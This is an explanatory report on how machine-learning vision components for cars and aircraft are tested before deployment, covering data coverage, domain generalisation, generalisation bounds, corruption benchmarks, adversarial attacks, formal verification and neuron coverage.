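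Slice scores cover only the properties that someone thought to label. Analysts can search for weak slices that nobody has labelled, but this is mostly useful once there are errors to explain.

### Covering combinations of conditions

The number of slices explodes when conditions combine. With twenty conditions of three values each, there are $3^{20}$ combinations, about 3.49 billion. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, suggested a more modest goal. They ask only that the data cover every combination of values for any $k$ of the conditions, where $k$ is a small number such as two. In its basic form, the $k$-projection coverage of a dataset is

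$$\text{cov}^k = \frac{\text{combinations of } k \text{ values that occur in the data}}{\text{combinations of } k \text{ values that are possible}}$$

If there are $n$ conditions with $v$ values each and no combination is impossible, the denominator is $\binom{n}{k} v^k$. For pairs of values in the example with twenty conditions, this is $190 \times 9 = 1{,}710$. One image shows many pairs at once, so the number of images needed can be much smaller still. Here is a case with three conditions:

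| Image | Weather | Light | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dry | day | town |
| B | dry | night | motorway |
| C | rain | day | motorway |
| D | rain | night | town |

There are twelve possible pairs, four each for weather and light, weather and road, and light and road. Images A, B and C contain nine of them, so their 2-projection coverage is 75%. Image D adds "rain, night", "rain, town" and "night, town", which brings coverage to 100%. The four images still show only half of the eight full combinations, and none shows rain at night on a motorway. If a detector fails only when three conditions occur together, a dataset with complete pair coverage may not reveal the failure.

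Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a detector for cars ahead, with six conditions such as weather, number of lanes and oncoming traffic. Their software started from five captured images and repeatedly looked for the combination that would raise coverage most. It then produced a matching image in a driving simulator. Six additional images were enough to cover every possible pair, although the six conditions allow 72 full combinations. (One pair was impossible, since a car can't drive in the second lane of a road that has only one.)

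A single image per pair is weak evidence, so the method lets experts require more images by assigning weights to values. If rain and night each have a weight of 3, full coverage requires nine images of rain at night. Full coverage shows only that the test set contains the required images, and the network could still fail on all of them. A similar measure for the network's internal activity, called neuron coverage, belongs with the tests of robustness.

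### Looking for defects on purpose

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, combine coverage with a deliberate search for errors. They borrow the idea from software testing, where a good test case is one that is likely to reveal a defect at reasonable cost. By analogy, a good test set contains inputs that give the network trouble, and an adequate one reveals defects of every class that engineers have identified as critical to safety. Their procedure has four steps:

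1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as $k$-projection coverage, and identify the class of defects that it addresses.
2. Apply the measure to the test set. If the result misses the target, collect new data.
3. Run the network on the new data. If its score drops, the new data have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping.
4. Optionally, repeat the process with another measure for another class of defects.

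They tried this on a network that recognises stop signs and on one that marks the pixels of railway track. For the stop signs, they started from a German collection with 43 classes of traffic sign and measured how many stop signs the network missed. For the railway, they trained a network on 4,200 images taken from trains and trams and tested it on 1,000 others. They scored it by mean intersection over union, which divides the area where prediction and label agree by the total area that either covers, then averages the result over the classes.

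| Change to the test images | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial snow on traffic signs | stop signs missed | 3.33% | 32.6% |
| Artificial fog on railway scenes | mean intersection over union | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Random noise on railway scenes | mean intersection over union | 57.89% | below 5% |

Before Sahu and Carlan added any fog, the railway images already contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a 2-projection coverage of 99.71%. The weather labels included sunny, cloudy and rainy but not fog, so the lack of foggy images did not lower the coverage. Coverage can therefore be high even when the data lack an important condition, if nobody listed that condition.

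The sizes of the drops are harder to interpret. Sahu and Carlan lacked the resources to collect new images, so they added snow, fog and noise to existing ones by computer, and they leave open whether synthetic data can replace real data. A strong enough snow filter would hide a stop sign from people too. Adding fog to a familiar photograph also tests something close to robustness, because the rest of the scene stays the same. Their most dramatic figure, 98.33% of stop signs missed, came from images constructed to trigger unusual activity inside the network, and such images may never occur on a road.

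Selecting test data because they lower the score also means that the new score no longer estimates the error rate in use. A network that misses 32.6% of snowy stop signs might miss very few stop signs over a year in a town with little snow. Engineers who use this method therefore need one test set of hard cases to find weaknesses and another that follows the operational profile to estimate how often those weaknesses cause errors in use, or at least two ways of weighting a single set.

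### Repeating the data collection

The data for all the tests so far can come from a single collection effort and share a peculiarity that nobody has noticed. To check for this, researchers can collect a new test set by the same procedure. In the best-known attempt, in 2019, Recht and colleagues replicated the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Other researchers had reused the original test sets for almost a decade, so there was good reason to suspect that the published networks had become adapted to them.

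Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images (ImageNetV2). But the networks' accuracy ranking stayed nearly the same, and a gain of one point on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. This suggests that reuse of the old test sets did not cause the drop, since reuse should have made gains on the old sets bring smaller and smaller gains on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the networks failed to generalise even to this small difference.

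In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues found that much of the difference came from the replication itself. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by how often people agreed that a picture showed its class. They had only a few answers per picture, so some doubtful pictures scored well by chance and entered the new set. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The same problem could arise when replicating a test set of road scenes, where the original instructions are likely to be even less exact. A drop in accuracy on the new set can mean that the network generalises badly or that the second team unintentionally chose harder images.

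A successful replication shows that a network's score doesn't depend on one particular batch of images, but it can't show how the network will perform in places that neither collection covers.

### Unseen hospitals, regions and cameras

For that, developers keep all the data from one hospital, region or type of sensor out of training and test the network on them. Researchers call each such source a domain, and the ability to cope with a new one domain generalisation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) states the usual definition. Given data from training domains $S_1, \ldots, S_M$, the goal is a function $f$ with the smallest possible expected loss on an unseen test domain with distribution $P_{te}$:

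$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{te}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

This is the first test here that directly measures the effect of distribution shift. $P_{te}$ is a good substitute for $P$, the distribution in actual use, only if the new site differs from the old ones in the way that later sites will.

The definition refers to a single test domain, which is a serious limitation. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used tissue images from five hospitals, one of which supplied 146,722 images for testing. With so many images, the error rate at that hospital is known almost exactly, but one hospital is still a sample of one for estimating how the network performs at new hospitals in general. Developers can learn more from the same data by training repeatedly, each time leaving out a different hospital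 and testing on it. The spread between the results gives some idea of how the network might perform at a sixth hospital.

Leakage can spoil this test too. Most developers start from a network that someone else has trained on a large general collection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* points out that the definition doesn't address such pretrained weights. If the collection included pictures much like those of the "unseen" domain, the network has already trained on very similar ones, and its developers may be unable to check.

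Methods that promise better generalisation have mostly disappointed on public benchmarks of this kind. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), researchers who compared 14 algorithms on the benchmark DomainBed found that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. On WILDS, a collection of ten datasets from real applications such as satellite imagery and tissue analysis, even methods that did very well on artificial tasks still had large gaps in performance at unseen sites. Several studies that Salaudeen and colleagues cite suggest that no specialised method consistently beats ordinary training on these benchmarks. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* extends the comparison to networks that combine several types of input and adds tests with corrupted or missing inputs, which earlier evaluations of such networks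 lacked.

### Does a good ordinary score predict a good score elsewhere?

Data from new sites are expensive, so it would be convenient if the ordinary held-out score predicted the score elsewhere. In 2021 Miller and colleagues reported that it often does. When they plotted the accuracy of many networks on familiar data against their accuracy on unfamiliar data, the points lay close to a straight line. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and colleagues state the condition as

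$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\right) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\right)\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all networks } f$$

where ID ("in-distribution") refers to data from the training source, OOD ("out-of-distribution") to data from elsewhere, and $a$ to the slope. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single point of accuracy is harder to gain.

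Even where the line holds, the network can be much less accurate at the new site. The line only means that a developer who picks the network with the best ordinary score will probably also pick one of the best for the new site. It doesn't help the developer choose between networks with practically equal scores, such as D'Amour and colleagues' fifty copies of ResNet-50. Many researchers nevertheless took the line as a sign that spurious cues, which raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it elsewhere, are rare in practice.

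Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 networks per dataset and recorded which networks classified each unfamiliar example correctly. They then used a search program to look for a subset of examples on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. To guard against chance results, they used one group of networks for the search and a separate group for the final measurement.

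| Data from the unseen source | Examples | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Tissue images from hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Tissue images from hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches, after training on photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

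The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy at the new site was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays, but −0.60 on the selected 77%. The networks that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs). In the wildlife photographs, the selected images tended to show animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rest looked more like the training data.

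Two comparisons suggest that a program searching for a negative correlation won't always find one. Random subsets kept a strongly positive correlation, and subsets of the images that most networks got wrong had a correlation near zero. The subset of sketches was very small, which also suggests that the search doesn't always succeed.

The correlations do not measure how much accuracy is gained or lost, however. Suppose that a better network gains 10 points on 23% of the X-rays and loses 1 point on the other 77%. It is still about 1.5 points more accurate overall, and the correlation on the larger group can be strongly negative even though the loss there is small. Whether such a loss matters depends on which patients are in the group. Salaudeen and colleagues claimed in the preprint's abstract that accuracy on the line is "often" an artefact of lumping different examples together, but in the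 conference version they wrote only that it "can be" one.

Label errors can also weaken or reverse the correlation between accuracy on the training source and accuracy on other sources. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation negative. They proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error outside the training source and found the same pattern in real datasets. A plausible reason is that a network can fit a wrongly labelled example only by using irrelevant details, which causes more errors when those details change. Developers with carelessly labelled data therefore have less reason to rely on the correlation.

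A related problem is whether success at one new site predicts success at another. Simply correlating the two scores would be misleading, because a generally better network tends to do better at both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, therefore first removes the part of each score that ordinary accuracy predicts and correlates only what is left:

$$\text{corr}\left(s_1 - \hat{s}_1,\; s_2 - \hat{s}_2\right)$$

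Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores on two unfamiliar test sets, and $\hat{s}_1$ and $\hat{s}_2$ are the scores predicted from ordinary accuracy. A hospital group could use the same calculation to check whether a good result in one city is a reason to expect a good result in another. A value near zero would mean that, once ordinary accuracy is known, the first result doesn't help predict the second.

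### Formal generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers a guarantee that needs no separate test set. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between a network's loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data from the same source. Because a network's success on its training data is partly luck, one classic approach, which *Generalization in Deep Learning* explains, replaces the gap of the trained network $\hat{f}$ with the worst gap of any function in $F$, the set of all functions that training could have produced:

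$$R(\hat{f}) - \hat{R}(\hat{f}) \;\le\; \sup_{f \in F}\left[R(f) - \hat{R}(f)\right]$$

For a finite set $F$ and a loss between 0 and 1, a standard calculation turns this into a number. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ independent training examples,

$$R(\hat{f}) \le \hat{R}(\hat{f}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |F| + \ln (1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with a million 32-bit parameters, which is small by current standards, can represent at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions, so $\ln|F|$ is about 22 million. With a million training images, the square root comes to 3.3, and the bound guarantees that the error rate is at most 330 percentage points above the training error. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it holds for every network, since no error rate can exceed 100%. The developers would need about 110 billion images to bring the guaranteed gap down to one percentage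 point.

If the developers instead test the finished network on 10,000 held-out images, there is only one function to consider, so $\ln|F|$ is zero. With $\delta = 0.05$, the same formula gives 1.2 percentage points. For most purposes, a clean test set is therefore an easier way to get this kind of guarantee.

Theorists have refined the bound by replacing the number of functions with better measures of what a network can express. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of examples for which the network could produce every possible labelling. Rademacher complexity measures how well the network could fit random labels. Neither helps much with deep networks, because these can fit random labels perfectly. Researchers have long known that worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic. In experiments from 1990, *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*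 found that the average error of small networks sometimes fell exponentially with the number of examples $m$, and in other cases fell in proportion to $1/m$, the rate that the VC bound guarantees.

Other measures use the size of the trained weights. One that EASA's study reviews is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\prod_{i=1}^{d} 4\,\lVert W_i \rVert_F^2$$

where $W_i$ contains the weights of layer $i$, $d$ is the number of layers, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the network gets its training examples right. The product explains much of the trouble with depth. If $\gamma$ and all the norms were 1, the factor of 4 per layer would still make the result about a trillion for a network of twenty layers. The study also warns that some measures of this kind go the wrong way, with higher values for networks that generalise better.

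EASA's study computed several generalisation bounds, first for miniature networks and then for the aviation cases. The bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size, where they gave some confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. They also behaved differently across network designs, so a conclusion about one design could not simply be applied to another. The study recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and error analysis.

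PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") are more promising. In a simple version, theorists assign every function a probability $P(f)$ before they see the data, and $\ln(1/P(\hat{f}))$ replaces $\ln|F|$. If training tends to end at functions that were assigned a high probability, the bound can be far tighter. *Generalization bounds* (2020) judged such bounds against seven criteria, including that they should not be vacuous. Its own PAC-Bayes bound met four, gave promising but inconclusive results on two, and did not address the remaining one.

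Even a tight bound of this type covers only new data from the same source as the training data. It would hold for the network that relies on black hair only until the network is applied to people with grey hair. Cima and colleagues therefore make any guarantee conditional on the inputs in use fitting the distribution identified during development, and someone has to keep checking this while the aircraft is in service.

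## How is robustness tested before deployment?

Robustness tests start from an input that a network handles correctly and disturb it slightly. The input's safe radius is the largest distance $\varepsilon$ within which no disturbance makes the output wrong, and the network is locally robust at that input up to this distance. Because the safe radius varies between images, developers usually fix $\varepsilon$, test many images and report the robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted disturbance. Testers cannot try every disturbance because there are too many. If each of the 3,072 colour values in an image of 32 by 32 pixels may stay the same or move up or down by one step, there are already $3^{3072}$ possible images. Testers can instead try a sample of disturbances, search for the worst one, or try to prove that no harmful one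 exists.

### What counts as a slight disturbance?

The result of a robustness test depends on how the distance between the original and altered images is measured. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, which suits faint noise across the whole image. The $L_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a large change in a few places or a tiny one everywhere. The $L_0$ distance is the number of values that change, which suits dead pixels or a small sticker.

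These measures are convenient for calculation but fit natural disturbances badly. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, therefore model haze, blur and changes in contrast directly. Their formula for haze mixes each colour value $x_i$ with the colour of the haze, $C$:

$$x'_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,x_i + \varepsilon\, C$$

At haze level 0 the image is unaltered, and at level 1 it is a single solid colour. White haze at level 0.5 turns a black pixel mid-grey, an $L_\infty$ change of 0.5. That is about 16 times the usual limit for attacks on small images (8/255), although people can still read a sign through it. Raising the limit to 0.5 would not help, because an attack could then turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no network could classify correctly for all the originals.

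### Graded corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test of robustness to natural disturbances. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, and cite a study in which training on one type of blur did not prepare networks for other types.

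Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a network $f$ with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A network can improve its mCE simply by being more accurate in general, so a relative version first subtracts the error rate on clean images:

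$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 44% of clean images and 84% of foggy ones, and a newer network misclassifies 24% and 64%. The newer network's lower error on foggy images gives it a corruption error of 64/84, or 76%, but its relative corruption error is 100% because fog adds 40 points to both networks' error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%, but relative robustness had hardly changed since AlexNet. SqueezeNet was slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but had a worse mCE, 104.4%.

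A second test, ImageNet-P, uses sequences of more than 30 frames in which, for example, a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. The score is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. Abrecht and colleagues count this flicker as brittleness. The test needs no labels, but a network that predicts the same wrong class for every frame gets a perfect score of zero.

Both tests measure average performance, whereas an attack looks for the worst case. The average should ideally weight each corruption by how often it occurs in use, but ImageNet-C weights all 15 equally, so a carmaker would have to substitute weights from the operational profile. The artificial effects are also simplified. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists a later benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the three-dimensional geometry of a scene to make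 effects such as fog more realistic. Good scores on any of these tests may not predict good performance on naturally different data.

### Searching for the worst disturbance

An adversarial search looks for the permitted change that raises the network's loss most. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step many times:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x_k), y)\right)$$

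The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The program moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and $\Pi$ brings any value beyond the limit back within it. When the program takes a single large step, this is the fast gradient sign method, which follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many tiny changes add up.

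If the search for a harmful change to an image succeeds, the developers can confirm the error by running the network on the altered image. If it fails, there may be no harmful change, or the search may have been too weak to find one. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true value.

Weak attacks have repeatedly made networks look more robust than they are (Talluri, 2026, *AUTO-ART*). In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning, and used it to retest more than 50 networks whose developers had tried to make them robust. In all but one case, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

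A common reason is gradient masking. Suppose a network first rounds every colour value to one of eight levels. A very small change to the input usually doesn't alter the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still cross a rounding threshold and mislead the network. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues defeated seven published defences that had this kind of flaw and listed warning signs, such as a single-step attack doing better than an iterative one, an attack that doesn't use gradients doing better than one that does, or attacks failing even when they can change the image without limit.

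AutoAttack also misses some errors. Talluri cites a newer attack that found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. Dai and colleagues tested 16 networks with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most harmful attack each time, accuracy was below random guessing, although average accuracy across the attacks had improved. A network trained to withstand one kind of change may have little protection against another.

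Breaking a new defence often requires a custom attack, which takes skill to write. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could write such attacks. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of real defences, while another broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These results predate the current models, so thorough adversarial testing has probably become easier since.

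### Bounding the safe radius from both sides

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the safe radius, and a proof gives a lower bound. Take an image with only two pixels, both with the value 0.5, and a network that reports a stop sign as long as the score

$$m = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 + 0.5\,x_2) - 0.1$$

is positive. For the original image, $m = 1 - 0.75 - 0.1 = 0.15$. Suppose that an attack lowers $x_2$ to 0.15. The score falls to −0.025 and the network misses the sign, so the safe radius in the $L_\infty$ distance is less than 0.35.

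A verifier can find a lower bound on the safe radius by calculating with ranges of values. If each pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the first term is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$ and the second at most $0.75 + 1.5\varepsilon$. The score is then at least $0.15 - 3.5\varepsilon$, which is positive for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.042. This proves that changing each pixel by less than 0.042 cannot hide the sign. The safe radius is therefore between 0.042 and 0.35.

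The proof is overly conservative because it assumes dark pixels in the first term and bright ones in the second, although both terms use the same pixels. A better verifier accounts for the shared pixels and shows that both sums stay positive in the relevant range. The score then simplifies to $0.5\,x_2 - 0.1$, which stays positive until $x_2$ falls to 0.2, so the safe radius is exactly 0.3.

Real networks rarely simplify like this, because many of the sums inside them can be either positive or negative within the permitted range. With $n$ such sums there are up to $2^n$ cases. Most leading verifiers first calculate quick-to-compute approximate bounds and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. They end with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

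Paterson and colleagues applied both approaches to haze on small photographs of German speed-limit signs. Their test starts at haze level 0.5, then moves to 0.75 if the network classifies the sign correctly and to 0.25 if it doesn't. The search keeps halving the interval until its width is at most 0.002. The misclassified picture at the end is a counterexample and gives an upper bound on the haze the network can tolerate. The correctly classified picture, which is slightly clearer, does not prove robustness to lighter haze, because the network could fail at a level the search skipped. For a proof, the researchers used a verifier called Marabou to check all haze levels up to a limit at once. On two small networks and 30 images, the results always matched those of the tests.

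| Image | Harmful pixel change, network 1A | Harmful pixel change, network 1B | Harmful haze level, network 1A | Harmful haze level, network 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On image 4, network 1B withstands a larger pixel change than network 1A but less haze. On image 114, the two networks have the same pixel distance, but network 1A withstands twice as much haze. The pixel distances are coarse, since the published results contain only the values 0.002, 0.006 and 0.010, but a developer who expected fog and chose a network by pixel distance could still easily choose the wrong one. A change of 0.002 is half of one colour step, too small to store in an ordinary image file. Measured by pixel distance, these networks have almost no robustness, yet they can recognise a sign through a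 good deal of haze.

The same study compared two larger networks that were 98.8% and 98.4% accurate on clear images. The first was more accurate at most haze levels, but the second was more accurate at haze levels above about 0.7 and under changes of contrast. Accuracy on one class of sign hardly fell in haze, because both networks assigned even a blank haze-coloured image to that class.

### Which networks can verifiers handle?

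Thirteen verifiers took part in the most recent annual competition, whose results the organisers presented in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report networks with anything from 100 to 138 million parameters. A problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property to prove and a time limit, often a minute or two. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are some of its results:

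| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
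| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the problems for VGG-16 allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far less to check than if every pixel could change. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems undecided, even though each colour value could change by only one step out of 255.

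No tool proved any of the traffic-sign problems. The traffic-sign networks have binary weights, which makes them small and fast, and the best of them classifies 96% of undisturbed German signs correctly. The competition also included an object detector of the YOLO ("you only look once") type, and α,β-CROWN proved 66 of its 72 problems. But the detector's makers had replaced most of the network with a much smaller one, and the images measured only 52 by 52 pixels.

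Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it becomes less accurate. One such network in the competition, trained on CIFAR-10 to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, classifies 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 95% for a standard network. For 35% of the images, its classification is provably correct under any change up to that size.

Verifiers can themselves be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples; the winner received one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, received none, although an AI coding agent had written it in two months. On the vision transformers, a tool that finished tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. It received no penalty, but the makers of this problem set had removed images with known adversarial examples and warn that the remaining images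 may not expose faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee for networks that are too large for these verifiers. Cohen and colleagues established it in 2019 for the $L_2$ distance. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with a probability of at least $p > 0.5$, the majority cannot change for any disturbance with an $L_2$ length below

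$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Disturbing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The shifted cloud still overlaps heavily with the old one, so only a limited share of the answers can change.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small image, shifts each value by about one and a half colour steps. Developers have to estimate $p$ from samples, which limits the radius they can certify. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, developers can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. The same result with 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 0.95.

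The guarantee applies to the majority answer, not to the original network's answer on a single image. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the network less accurate. Running a network thousands of times per image is also slow, which matters if a car must compute certificates while driving. A radius of 0.95 covers very little haze, since white haze at level 0.5 can move a small dark image by an $L_2$ distance of more than 20.

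### A worked example with stop signs

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, the worked example that BSI published in January 2025, follows a robustness requirement from the vehicle down to a test result. A safety analysis first sets how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this, the frame rate and the braking distance, engineers derive three requirements for the network:

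- It must detect a stop sign in the correct location in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must be right about that in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

At 30 frames per second, the limit on false detections would still allow a false stop sign about every three seconds, so later software has to combine frames before the car brakes. If the 95% detection limit is an average over all signs, a network could meet it even if one sign in twenty went undetected in every frame until the car reached the junction.

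Hawkins combines the three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision summarises the share of a detector's reports that are correct as it finds more of the signs. A report counts as correct only if its box sufficiently overlaps the labelled one. Hawkins says that developers must justify this translation. A detector that never gave a false alarm but found only 90% of the signs would meet the target with a score of 0.90 and still fail the 95% requirement.

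The robustness requirement is that the target must hold under all of these conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

The data must represent every viable combination out of 1,728. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, excluding signs that don't exist in Britain. These images contain too little heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic images, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. People who did not work on the network assemble the final test set and add cases that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

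Fog is expected to be especially difficult for the car's camera, so the network should perform at least as well in fog as a competent human driver. Hawkins reports that, when tested with DeepCert, the selected network keeps its mean average precision at 0.90 or above up to haze level 0.5. But Hawkins gives no figure for human drivers and no haze level for "high" fog, so readers cannot tell from this result whether the network meets either requirement. The network is called "Model 3b", a name also used for a speed-sign classifier in Paterson and colleagues' study, so the reported precision curve may be an illustration rather than a measurement of the stop-sign detector.

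Haze levels can be roughly converted into distances on a road. In the usual physical model of fog, an object at distance $d$ has a haze level of about $1 - e^{-3d/V}$, where $V$ is the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, a sign 80 metres away has a haze level of about 0.9. The level drops to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign, which is the stopping distance that Britain's Highway Code gives for 30 miles per hour. A network tested only up to 0.5 could therefore miss the sign for most of the 80 metres in which it is supposed to detect it.

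### Neuron coverage

Some testers look inside the network to decide whether they have tested enough. In conventional software, they measure which parts of the code their tests have run, and standards for cars and aircraft require such measurements for critical programs. Pei and colleagues transferred the idea to neural networks in 2017. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test set $T$:

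$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{n : \text{out}(n, x) > t \ \text{for some}\ x \in T\}\right|}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepConcolic, a tool that uses such measures to generate tests. It picks a neuron that no test has activated yet and calculates a small change to an existing image that would activate the neuron. The tool discards the new image if it is too far from the original. If the image is close enough but the network assigns it to a different class, the tool has found an adversarial example.

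High coverage is easy to reach, and it is a poor indicator of how many errors a test set will expose. If each image activates a random 30% of the neurons, ten images together activate about 97% of them. In 2019 Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its inputs that a network misclassified. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues modified attack programs to raise coverage as well. With higher coverage, the programs found fewer errors and produced less natural images. Yan and colleagues reported in the same year that searches guided by coverage exposed fewer errors than searches guided by gradients.

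Defenders of coverage have replied in two ways. In 2022, Yang and colleagues repeated Yan and colleagues' experiments with a larger network and confirmed that gradients were the better guide to errors. But adversarial training on the errors found with gradients did not remove those found with coverage, so the two searches seem to expose different weaknesses. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues argued for measuring how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed instead of measuring single neurons, and reported that this tracks the diversity of a test set much better. Even so, a coverage figure does not estimate the error rate. Coverage is more useful for suggesting where to search next, provided that someone checks whether the resulting images could occur in use.

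### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a series of documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, became a Draft International Standard in December 2025, when ISO (2025) circulated it for review and comment.

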